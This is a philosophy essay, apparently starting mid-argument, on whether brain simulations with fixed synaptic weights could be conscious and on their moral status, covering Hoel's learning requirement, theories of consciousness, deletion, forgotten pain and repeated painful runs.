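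Hoel also claims that people need continual learning to follow a conversation. But Molaison could follow one using his working memory, which might have depended on persistent firing. If persistent firing counts as learning, some fixed-weight simulations could learn too. If only synaptic changes count, Hoel needs evidence that conversation depends on them. Some evidence suggests that short-term plasticity helps with working memory, but this would only count against a copy that lacked short-term plasticity.

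A brief freeze is harder for Hoel to accommodate, because he argues that learning must be present whenever a system is conscious. Suppose a theory based on learning allows gaps, moments when a person is conscious but isn't learning. Hoel argues that during a gap we could replace the person with a static system that behaves identically. If the replacement is unconscious according to the theory, the theory's prediction has changed without any change in behaviour. If the replacement is conscious according to the theory, the theory is trivial. He concludes that the theory can't allow any gaps.

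But ruling out gaps in learning leads to the same kind of mismatch. If learning must be present whenever a person is conscious, the woman stops seeing the green light when a device freezes her synapses for 100 milliseconds, even though her behaviour and reports don't change.

Hoel could reply that researchers should also test for learning. If the device stopped a synapse from changing, the woman might perform slightly differently the next day. This would be evidence that she did not learn but, as Wearing's diary illustrates, only weak evidence that she was unconscious. And if none of her synapses had been about to change, no later test would detect the freeze.

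His framework leaves open whether an occasional mismatch is enough to refute a theory, so he could also say that it isn't. That would help with the brief freeze, but it would weaken his argument against gaps. If a few mismatches don't refute a theory, one that arises because a person stops learning for 100 milliseconds might not refute it either.

The requirement must also specify a period in which learning has to occur, because most of a normal brain's synaptic weights barely change over a millisecond. If it requires some learning over each minute, experience would depend on later changes, as it did in the minute-long freeze. If Hoel instead requires only that the brain be able to learn at each moment, he needs to explain why a capacity that may go unused matters to present experience.

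### Objections from rival metaphysics

In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the blogger jacktlab objects that Hoel assumes illusionism and interactionist dualism are both false. Illusionism, as jacktlab treats it, is the view that there is nothing to explain about consciousness beyond the processes that make people report it. Interactionist dualism is the view that a non-physical mind affects the physical world.

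An illusionist would not accept that a theory Hoel calls trivial is therefore false. jacktlab compares the debate to one about ghosts. Suppose some scientists explain every medium's report of a ghost by the medium's psychology. Other scientists could complain that this explains nothing about the ghosts themselves, but the complaint assumes that ghosts exist. The psychological explanation can still make predictions that experiments could refute, such as when a medium will report a ghost.

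An interactionist dualist would look for evidence inside the system as well as in its behaviour. If neurons fired in ways that physics could not explain, this might be evidence that a mind was affecting them. Hoel leaves out such evidence when he treats a language model's outputs as the only relevant data.

In a reply under the essay, a commenter who appears to be Hoel calls illusionism and dualism extreme and says that language models would be unconscious on either view. The commenter argues that if consciousness is an illusion, language models don't have it, and that a non-physical mind would have great difficulty affecting a computer without disrupting its code. This is a reasonable defence of Hoel's conclusion about language models, but it doesn't help him show that consciousness requires learning, because illusionists and dualists could have reasons unrelated to learning for thinking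 that language models are unconscious.

Hoel also assumes that a scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists. He acknowledges that without this assumption, he could conclude only that no informative theory counts certain systems as conscious. That conclusion is much weaker than showing that they aren't conscious, because some truths about consciousness may be impossible to test. The woman's frozen duplicate, for example, might be conscious even if no experiment could settle the question.

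### Learning to be conscious

A theory can hold that consciousness requires past learning but not ongoing learning. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans thinks that a brain learns to be conscious. Closer To Truth's *Cleeremans’s Learned Consciousness via Radical Plasticity* describes his radical plasticity thesis, in which the brain does this by learning to represent, evaluate and predict the consequences of its own representations. A newly formed network might respond to red without representing that response, but could learn to represent it with experience.

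Cleeremans's thesis explains how a brain becomes conscious, but it doesn't follow that the brain must keep learning to stay conscious. Someone who learned to read as a child may still be able to read after losing the ability to learn new words. Similarly, a frozen copy of an adult brain might still be able to represent its own states if it preserves the connections that support this ability. The thesis would be a much stronger reason to doubt consciousness in a simulation whose weights were random and never changed, because it would never have learned to represent anything about itself.

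A theory might also require the copy to have learned these things itself. An accurate copy has the results of the original's learning but has never learned anything. If consciousness depends on how the system now represents its own activity, how it got its weights shouldn't matter. If it depends on the system's actual past, even a copy with full plasticity would not be conscious when first switched on, although it would respond just as the original brain would. The first interpretation seems more plausible, because otherwise two systems that are identical now could differ in consciousness only because of their histories. Hoel notes that some existing theories may require only past learning, and so would not meet his own requirement.

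### Learning as a marker

The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the biologist Eva Jablonka connect learning and consciousness through evolution. They use the term "unlimited associative learning" for an open-ended ability to learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, and to build on earlier learning. A simple animal might learn to avoid an odour paired with a shock, but an animal with unlimited associative learning could learn that a new combination of colour, shape and smell predicts food, even if each feature alone predicts nothing. It could then learn that another signal predicts the combination.

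Ginsburg and Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of the evolutionary transition to consciousness. They think that an animal needs several other capacities to learn in this way, such as combining information from different senses and assigning value to it, and that these capacities together are enough for a simple form of consciousness. Finding unlimited associative learning in a species would therefore be evidence that the species is conscious.

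A marker can be missing when the thing it indicates is present. A frozen copy of an animal's brain would fail a test of unlimited associative learning because its synapses can't change, but the systems that combine and evaluate information might still work. So its failure would be only weak evidence that it was unconscious. The same failure would be stronger evidence in a species we knew little about, because the animals might lack those systems altogether.

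### What the main theories imply

Integrated information theory, recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory do not require a system to be currently learning in order to be conscious. But they differ on whether a computer program can be conscious, so none of them provides a simple answer about a frozen simulation.

According to IIT, consciousness depends on how a physical system's parts could affect one another in its current state. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that a system whose activity has stopped changing might be conscious, perhaps with an experience of "pure presence". If so, a living brain with frozen synapses could be conscious too, since its neurons still affect one another. Freezing the synapses might change the details of its experience if they count as parts of the system with several possible states. But the theory's supporters think that an ordinary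 digital computer would experience nothing, or at least nothing like what we experience, even if its program did everything a person can. They attribute this to the computer's physical organisation, so adding plasticity to the simulated brain would not change their conclusion.

Recurrent processing theory would probably count the frozen living brain as conscious, because signals could still return from higher visual areas to lower ones. The same might be true of a simulation, since the theory does not require neurons made of living tissue. We would still need to decide whether loops in a program are the right kind. In a brain, the loops are physical connections between cells, while a computer represents them as numbers that it updates in sequence. A supporter of the theory could answer either way without appealing to learning.

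Global workspace theory requires a system to broadcast information, making it widely available. Doerig and colleagues describe a simple network that does this with fixed weights and no learning. It receives information from two senses, keeps it by copying activity from each layer to the next, and lets other processes use it at any step. A frozen copy of a brain could still fail to meet this requirement, because its fixed synapses might not sustain the activity that holds information in the workspace. Restoring short-term plasticity might fix this without giving the copy any lasting ability to learn.

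The table shows what each theory probably implies if the copied weights are accurate and the activity stays close to normal. Except for IIT's conclusion about computers, these are inferences from what each theory requires, and a theory's supporters might disagree with some of them.

| Theory | Role of learning | Living brain with frozen synapses | Fixed-weight simulation on an ordinary computer |
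|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Not required | Conscious | Not conscious in anything like our way, with or without plasticity |
| Recurrent processing theory | Not required | Conscious | Conscious if simulated loops count |
| Global workspace theory | Not required | Conscious if it can hold and broadcast information | Conscious on the same condition, if simulated broadcasting counts |
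| O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory | Plasticity is part of the conscious process | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious |
| Hoel's requirement, using his definition of a static system | Required now, but changes in activity might count | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |
| Hoel's requirement, if only lasting changes count | Required now | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Cleeremans's radical plasticity thesis | Required in the past | Probably conscious | Possibly conscious if it keeps what the original brain learned |
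| Ginsburg and Jablonka's unlimited associative learning | A marker of consciousness | No verdict from failing the test | No verdict from failing the test |

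## What the absence of learning means for moral status

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a simulation with fixed weights could feel anything. But if a simulated mouse feels pain, does its inability to learn change how we should treat it?

How much the absence of learning matters depends partly on what gives a being moral status. *The Interests of Digital Minds* uses the example of a dog. If an owner who dislikes dogs lets you kick his dog, you don't wrong him, but the kick is still wrong because it harms the dog. Philosophers disagree about which features of the dog make harming it wrong. Gidney, in *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, sorts their proposals by whether they require consciousness. The ability to learn is not on Gidney's list, but several of the listed grounds involve abilities that learning supports.

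The philosopher Peter Singer bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a simulated mouse that feels pain has moral status whether or not it can learn. Learning matters only through its effects on what the mouse feels, and it can reduce or increase suffering. A mouse that can learn will avoid a hot surface after a burn or two, while a copy that can't learn may keep walking onto it. But the copy also can't come to dread the cage where experimenters hurt it.

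The inability to learn might also be unpleasant in itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, worries that early conscious software would have many deficits and would experience them. Clive Wearing's distress at seeming to wake up again and again suggests how this could happen to a copy of a person. K.C., however, stayed friendly and cooperative despite severe amnesia. A copied fly probably couldn't notice that it was forgetting anything.

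### Desires, plans and a sense of self

Some philosophers base moral status on desires instead. Gidney discusses a thought experiment by Peter Carruthers about a man called Phenumb, who has ordinary sensations but feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to get it. Carruthers thinks we should still sympathise with Phenumb when he fails, and extends this to beings with no conscious experience at all, as long as they have desires that others can frustrate. Gidney rejects this and argues that if two beings differ only in that one is conscious and the other could never be, the conscious one has significantly higher status.

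A frozen copy of a person would keep the desires that person had when copied. Suppose the copy wants to know whether her daughter passed an exam. She is upset to hear that her daughter failed, and an hour later she asks again. For Carruthers, the harm lies in coming to believe that something she strongly wanted to avoid has happened. The copy would suffer that harm every time she asked, rather than once as an ordinary mother would, so her inability to learn gives us a reason to be more careful with her.

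Other views require autonomy, the ability to set goals and act on them. A frozen copy could make choices about what was in front of her. With a notebook she might manage a project that took weeks, though she would have to trust notes she didn't remember writing.

Her consent would also be easy to abuse. If she refused a painful experiment, the experimenter could wait until she had forgotten the conversation and then try a different wording. If she said yes on the hundredth attempt, her answer would mean very little. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people could use exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses. A frozen mind would be vulnerable to this even without copies, because it would forget each attempt.

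Michael Tooley ties moral standing to self-awareness, which many people also regard as part of being a person. A frozen copy of an adult would know her name and remember her life up to the copying, although her picture of herself would gradually go out of date. A frozen copy of a mouse might not be self-aware, but if the mouse isn't either, the fixed weights wouldn't be the cause.

A being's potential may also affect its moral status. Bostrom and Shulman cite Shelly Kagan's view that a human baby has a higher status because of what it can become. They suggest that a system has more of this potential if a small change would be enough to realise it. Frozen simulations differ greatly in how large a change they would need. Ecker and colleagues could turn plasticity in their simulated cortex on and off, whereas the fly model by Shiu and colleagues has no learning rule to turn on. On this view,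 two simulations that behaved identically could differ in status because one contained a disabled learning rule. This difference might affect how much each could lose, but it seems irrelevant to how bad a burn would be for either.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. In a 2015 draft, they note that on a broadly utilitarian view, the relevant differences would be in the capacity for pain and pleasure, and on a broadly Kantian view, they would be in rational capacities. If a simulation feels pain, lacking plasticity makes no direct difference to its capacity for pain and pleasure. Lacking plasticity could make some difference to its rational capacities, because it limits how long the simulation can reason about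 something before losing track.

### What deletion takes away

Deleting a simulated animal need not cause it pain, so if deletion harms the animal, the harm is mainly the loss of good experiences it would otherwise have had. On Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests, the seriousness of such a loss depends on how good the future would have been and how closely the being's present mind is connected with its future mind. A newborn baby, for example, may have a long life ahead but has few psychological connections to it.

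A simplified version of this idea gives the harm of deletion as

$$H = \sum_k c_k\,v_k$$

where $v_k$ is how good year $k$ would be, and $c_k$ is a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the connection between the mind now and the mind in that year. Suppose that a copied woman would have ten good years, each worth 1. If she can learn and $c_k$ is 0.8 throughout, deletion costs her 8. If her weights are fixed and $c_k$ is only 0.3, it costs her 3.

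These numbers are invented, and a frozen copy's connections to her future might not be so weak. She wouldn't remember this year in the next one, and she would struggle to carry out long plans. But her character and old memories would stay the same, while an ordinary person's would change. If character matters more than new memories, she could even be more closely connected to her future than an ordinary person is to theirs. The value of each year is also uncertain. She couldn't deepen a new friendship, but she could enjoy the same piece of music every evening as if for the first time.

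That discount doesn't apply to pain she feels now, because her interest in ending it doesn't depend on a connection with a future mind. The same is true of pain that experimenters plan to cause tomorrow. On McMahan's account, her present interest in avoiding that pain may be weak, but she will have a full-strength interest in ending it when she feels it. So someone could consistently hold that deleting a frozen simulation is a minor harm but that hurting it is as bad as hurting one that learns.

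Backups reduce the harm of deletion further. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson suggests that deleting an emulated human brain is as repugnant as killing a person if no other copy exists. Suppose a laboratory saves a file of a woman's brain, runs a copy for a year and then deletes the copy. If the copy could learn, deleting it destroys a year of memories. If its weights were fixed, it differs from the file only in its current activity, so restarting from the file might lose only the last minute or so of thought. A frozen simulation is therefore unusually easy to back up. Even so, BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* asks whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect the dignity of the software.

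A more radical view is that deletion never kills a simulated observer. *Law without law* (2017) reaches this conclusion from a theory that starts with observers' states instead of a physical world. The paper also holds that starting a simulation doesn't create an observer, but leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer makes anyone more likely to suffer. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses a related theory, warns against treating deletion as harmless on these grounds. Even if the observer's experience could still continue in some form, we would need further assumptions about consciousness, welfare and identity to draw any moral conclusion.

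### Pain that nobody remembers

Doctors sometimes give patients a sedative such as midazolam before an unpleasant procedure. A patient may answer questions and even groan or complain during the procedure, but remember little or nothing of it afterwards.

If a hospital saved money by giving patients a drug that only prevented memory, without any painkiller, most of us would object because the patients would be in pain during the procedure, even if they later forgot it. According to an article from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, what pain feels like seems to be part of why causing it is wrong. Remembering the pain can add a further harm, such as fear of the next procedure.

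Real sedatives are a less clear example, because they also make patients calmer and drowsier. A patient who remembers nothing may have felt less at the time, so we can't assume that every forgotten procedure was painful. People with profound amnesia are a clearer example because they aren't sedated. Henry Molaison could worry about whether he had said something wrong, and the fact that he would soon forget would not have excused hurting him.

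Comparing simulations with these people supports the claim that if a being feels pain, its inability to remember the pain doesn't make the pain unimportant. The comparison gives us no reason to think that a simulation feels pain. We are confident that Molaison and the sedated patients could suffer because they had human brains, and we already knew that people with such brains can suffer. A simulated brain runs on a computer and may leave out much more than memory. The comparison is also imperfect because neither amnesia nor a sedative stops all the synapses in a brain from changing.

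Forgetting also makes suffering harder to detect. A real mouse that has been hurt may later avoid the place where it happened, and an observer who wasn't there could notice this. A frozen simulation of a mouse would behave as if nothing had happened. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes a common worry that researchers could create suffering on an enormous scale without knowing it. This risk is probably greater for frozen simulations, because the only evidence would come from watching the painful run or examining its records.

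### The same painful minute 100 times

Suppose experimenters simulate a mouse that feels pain for one minute. They then restore its starting state and repeat the same minute, for a total of 100 runs. The simulation is deterministic, so every run is identical. Is this worse than running the minute once?

An experimenter could run a repeated-pain experiment on a frozen simulation without meaning to. Repeating a stimulus and waiting for the activity to settle each time effectively resets the simulation, so a routine test for habituation would become such an experiment if the stimulus hurt.

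The mouse in run 57 doesn't know about the first 56 runs and isn't any more used to the pain, so the number of other runs makes no difference to its experience. If we simply add up the one minute of pain in each run, 100 runs contain 100 minutes.

If the mouse remembered the 100 runs, it might become frightened before each new one. Two minutes of fear before each of the last 99 runs would add 198 minutes of fear to the 100 minutes of pain. Alternatively, the mouse might get used to the stimulus and suffer less. If the experimenters allowed it to escape, and it learned how to after ten runs, it would have only ten minutes of pain. Memory could therefore increase or reduce the mouse's suffering, so we can't say in general that remembered pain is worse than forgotten pain.

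Some philosophers would reject the simple addition. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, contrasts two views of brains in identical conscious states. Duplication holds that two such brains have two experiences that feel exactly alike, while Unification holds that there is only one experience, produced by both brains. On Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, and neither would the last 99 runs of the mouse.

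Bostrom defends Duplication. He finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed somewhere. He also notes that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do. If Unification were true, we could then never cause any new pain or pleasure, and worrying about the experiences our actions produce would make no sense.

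He also argues that Unification would make it hard to explain how we learn anything from measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K even if it is really 2.7 K. Such mistakes are rare, so our own measurement of 2.7 K is good evidence. But if identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, the many correct observations that feel the same would no longer outnumber the rare mistakes.

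The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, whose thought experiment about a scattered brain inspired some of the replay arguments, defended Unification. He imagined two identical brains on one operating table, with surgeons swapping small matching pieces until all the matter had changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would seem to end up on the other side of the table, even though you didn't move across at any step. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that a defender of Duplication can say there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

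Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks a similar question about good lives. He imagines that we can scan a dying woman, Alice, and run the rest of her life as an emulation, either once or many times. He describes two intuitions. According to replication futility, running Alice's life many times is no better than running it once. According to replication inferiority, the repetitions may add something, but less than the same number of different people's lives would. Kent doesn't claim to have a satisfactory answer, but he finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

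Someone could accept replication futility without Unification by agreeing that each run produces a separate experience but denying that the later ones add any value. This version avoids Bostrom's argument about evidence because it lets us count the experiences separately. But it still implies that we may torture someone freely if an exact copy has already suffered in the same way, which is hard to accept.

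Kent doesn't discuss pain, and his reasons for doubting the value of repeated lives don't apply well to it. One reason is that a world of identical lives is less interesting than a varied one. This may be a good reason to prefer variety among happy lives, but being less interesting doesn't make pain less bad. Another reason is justice, since it seems unfair to give Alice many lives when others could have had one each. But by the same reasoning, it seems unfair to make one mouse suffer 100 times when 100 mice could have suffered once each, so justice would make repeated pain worse.

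The table shows how the views would apply to the three versions of the experiment, if we extend Kent's two intuitions to pain.

| View | One run | 100 runs with resets | 100 remembered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1 minute of pain | 100 minutes | 100 minutes, plus any fear |
| Unification | 1 minute of pain | 1 minute | Up to 100 minutes, plus any fear, if memory makes each run feel different |
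| Replication futility | As bad as 1 minute | As bad as 1 minute | Worse, depending on how much the runs differ |
| Replication inferiority | As bad as 1 minute | Between 1 and 100 minutes | Closer to 100 minutes, plus any fear |

Kent argues that if identical runs add no value, as replication futility holds, then runs that differ only by a brief change in the shade of one pixel can add very little, because such a tiny difference shouldn't matter much. He then wonders whether one worker ant's life, or one cow's or sheep's, is really so different from another's. Anyone who accepts replication futility for pain may therefore have to say that 100 sheep with very similar injuries suffer little more, in total, than one sheep does, which seems a good reason to reject it.

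It isn't always obvious what counts as a separate run. Kent points out that we could describe one computer as several by imagining each of its wires split lengthwise. Bostrom answers that imagining the split changes nothing, but adding a layer of insulation along every wire would create two computers, because each half could then respond to different input without affecting the other. By this test, two frozen simulations would count as separate runs, just as two plastic ones would. Playing a recording of the first painful minute 99 more times wouldn't add any runs, because the recording couldn't respond to input.

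Bostrom also argues that there could be a fraction of an experience. He imagines a computer with unreliable parts that happens, by luck, to carry out every step of a conscious program correctly. Since there seems to be no exact level of reliability at which experience begins, he suggests that such a run might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience. It would feel the same as a whole one, but there would be less of it. This argument gives us no reason to think that a frozen simulation has only part of an animal's experience, or to discount its pain, because a simulated synapse with a fixed weight does exactly what its program specifies.

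Bostrom and Shulman list repetition among the things that could increase the amount of conscious experience, and tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much of it as running it once. For pain, the arguments for counting every run seem stronger than the arguments against.

### Treating a copy like the original

Researchers have to decide how to treat brain simulations without knowing whether any of them feel pain. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge quotes him, we should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. If it would be cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, we shouldn't pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls this a "better safe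 than sorry" strategy. He doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it.

Because the strategy depends on how we treat the original, its results differ by species. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods. By analogy, an experiment on an emulated mouse should face similar scrutiny, while one on an emulated fly would need no licence. Andregg's caution about what his company's virtual fly might experience exceeds what British law requires for real flies.

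Someone could argue that Sandberg's presumption never applied to a copy known to lack plasticity. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's definition of an emulation as software that has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, with all relevant functions present at some level of description. A frozen copy lacks a function that the original has, so it arguably isn't an emulation in this sense.

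This is too quick, because plasticity may be relevant to some mental properties and not others. It is clearly relevant to whether a simulated mouse will remember an injury tomorrow, but much less clearly relevant to whether the injury hurts now. It seems better to apply the presumption to one mental property at a time. For a simulated mouse without plasticity, we should drop the assumption that it can develop a lasting fear of a cage, but keep the assumption that a pinch could hurt unless we have a separate reason to think that pain requires plasticity.

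Other omissions could weaken the presumption more. If a model leaves out the neurons that respond to injury, or the brain regions that make injury unpleasant, we have a much better reason to doubt that it feels pain. Missing neuromodulators might matter too, depending on what they contribute to pain in the original animal. The presumption is therefore weaker for the Shiu model, which also lacks neuromodulation and background activity, than for a simulation that lacks only the learning rule.

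### Failed tests and lifelike behaviour

Failing a learning test, like lacking unlimited associative learning, is weaker evidence against sentience in a frozen simulation than in an unfamiliar species. The difference can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose biologists discover a new species and think it has a 50% chance of being sentient. Suppose also that 10% of sentient species and 80% of non-sentient species would fail a certain learning test. If the new species fails, the probability that it is sentient drops to about 11%. But a simulation whose designers omitted every rule for changing its weights is certain to fail the same test whether or not it is sentient. Its failure is therefore not evidence either way, and if we began by giving it a 50% chance of being sentient, the probability stays at 50%.

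Leaving out plasticity could still count against sentience if we take theories such as Hoel's seriously. If we give a 20% probability to the claim that consciousness requires lasting changes in synapses, and would otherwise give a simulation a 50% chance of being conscious, the missing plasticity lowers that chance to 40%. This reduction comes from our confidence in the theory, so we could calculate it without running a test.

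If a simulation includes plasticity but still fails to learn, its activity might be very unlike the original brain's. In the model by Minnick and colleagues, for example, different odours activated nearly the same Kenyon cells. Such a failure would then be some evidence against sentience, because whatever disrupted learning might also have disrupted the activity that produces feelings.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of sentience for a similar reason. A programmer can make a virtual mouse squeal whenever something touches its tail, whether or not the mouse feels anything. Trained controllers could make the virtual flies walk convincingly with little input from the brain model. Bostrom and Shulman make a related point about software agents that learn from rewards. If engineers penalised such an agent whenever its simulated pain sensors were triggered, it could learn to protect a damaged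 limb, avoid whatever triggers the sensors and look for virtual painkillers. It could therefore meet many of the behavioural criteria scientists use to identify pain in animals.

These agents would pass tests that a frozen copy of a mouse would fail, but they aren't necessarily more likely to feel pain, because the copy may have much more of the mouse's internal structure. Bostrom and Shulman think the agents' behaviour could indicate something morally relevant, though they accept that an agent might behave in the right way but lack important internal features. They also warn against relying on superficial features, since an agent that works with spreadsheets could share important features with a sentient animal without looking like one.

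A more informative test would be whether a simulation responds to injury for the same reasons as the original animal. Researchers could compare activity in the circuits that process pain in both, then simulate the effect of a painkiller on the receptors it acts on. If the simulation's response to injury weakened as the animal's does, without anyone having trained it to do so, that would be good evidence that the simulation had copied part of the mechanism. It wouldn't prove that the mechanism produces a feeling when it runs on a computer.

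### The case against granting status

Chomanski describes Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a program that simulated only voltages and spikes would be unconscious, however accurately it behaved, and adding plasticity wouldn't make it conscious.

Gidney is more agnostic, arguing that we can't determine whether an emulation is conscious, and so can't determine its moral status. But this uncertainty isn't a reason to assume it has none. Many people who work on the ethics of artificial minds think that a being deserves some consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that its interests matter. If a simulation has a 5% chance of feeling pain, we might count each minute of possible pain as 5% of a minute of actual pain.

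A problem with this approach is that simulations are easy to repeat. If a simulated mouse had only a one-in-a-million chance of feeling pain, a billion one-minute painful runs would count as much as 1,000 minutes of certain pain. The total would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. A critic could reasonably refuse to let such a guess decide what scientists may do.

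Protecting emulations can also be expensive. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry about emulated patients with incurable mental illnesses. If it is wrong to let a human patient with the same illness die, it may also be wrong to switch off the emulation, and a laboratory could end up maintaining many emulations with no prospect of a cure. Frozen copies would reduce this cost if pausing them did little harm, but someone would still have to decide whether a copy that can't form new memories counts as one of these patients.

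Strict protection for simulations could also harm real animals. Scientists are interested in brain simulations partly as a cheaper way to do animal experiments. Suppose a simulated mouse has a 5% chance of feeling pain, a real mouse has a 95% chance, and any pain would be equally bad for both. An experiment on one real mouse then causes as much expected pain as the same experiment on 19 simulated mice. A rule that banned the simulation and allowed the real experiment would probably increase suffering.

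This is an argument against an outright ban, but it doesn't justify running painful simulations carelessly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that there may be fewer excuses for harming digital minds than animals, because it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. A modeller who wants to study how a simulated mouse finds food could disconnect the neurons that respond to injury. If the experiment needs a painful stimulus, the modeller could save the results of the first run and reuse them instead of repeating the run.
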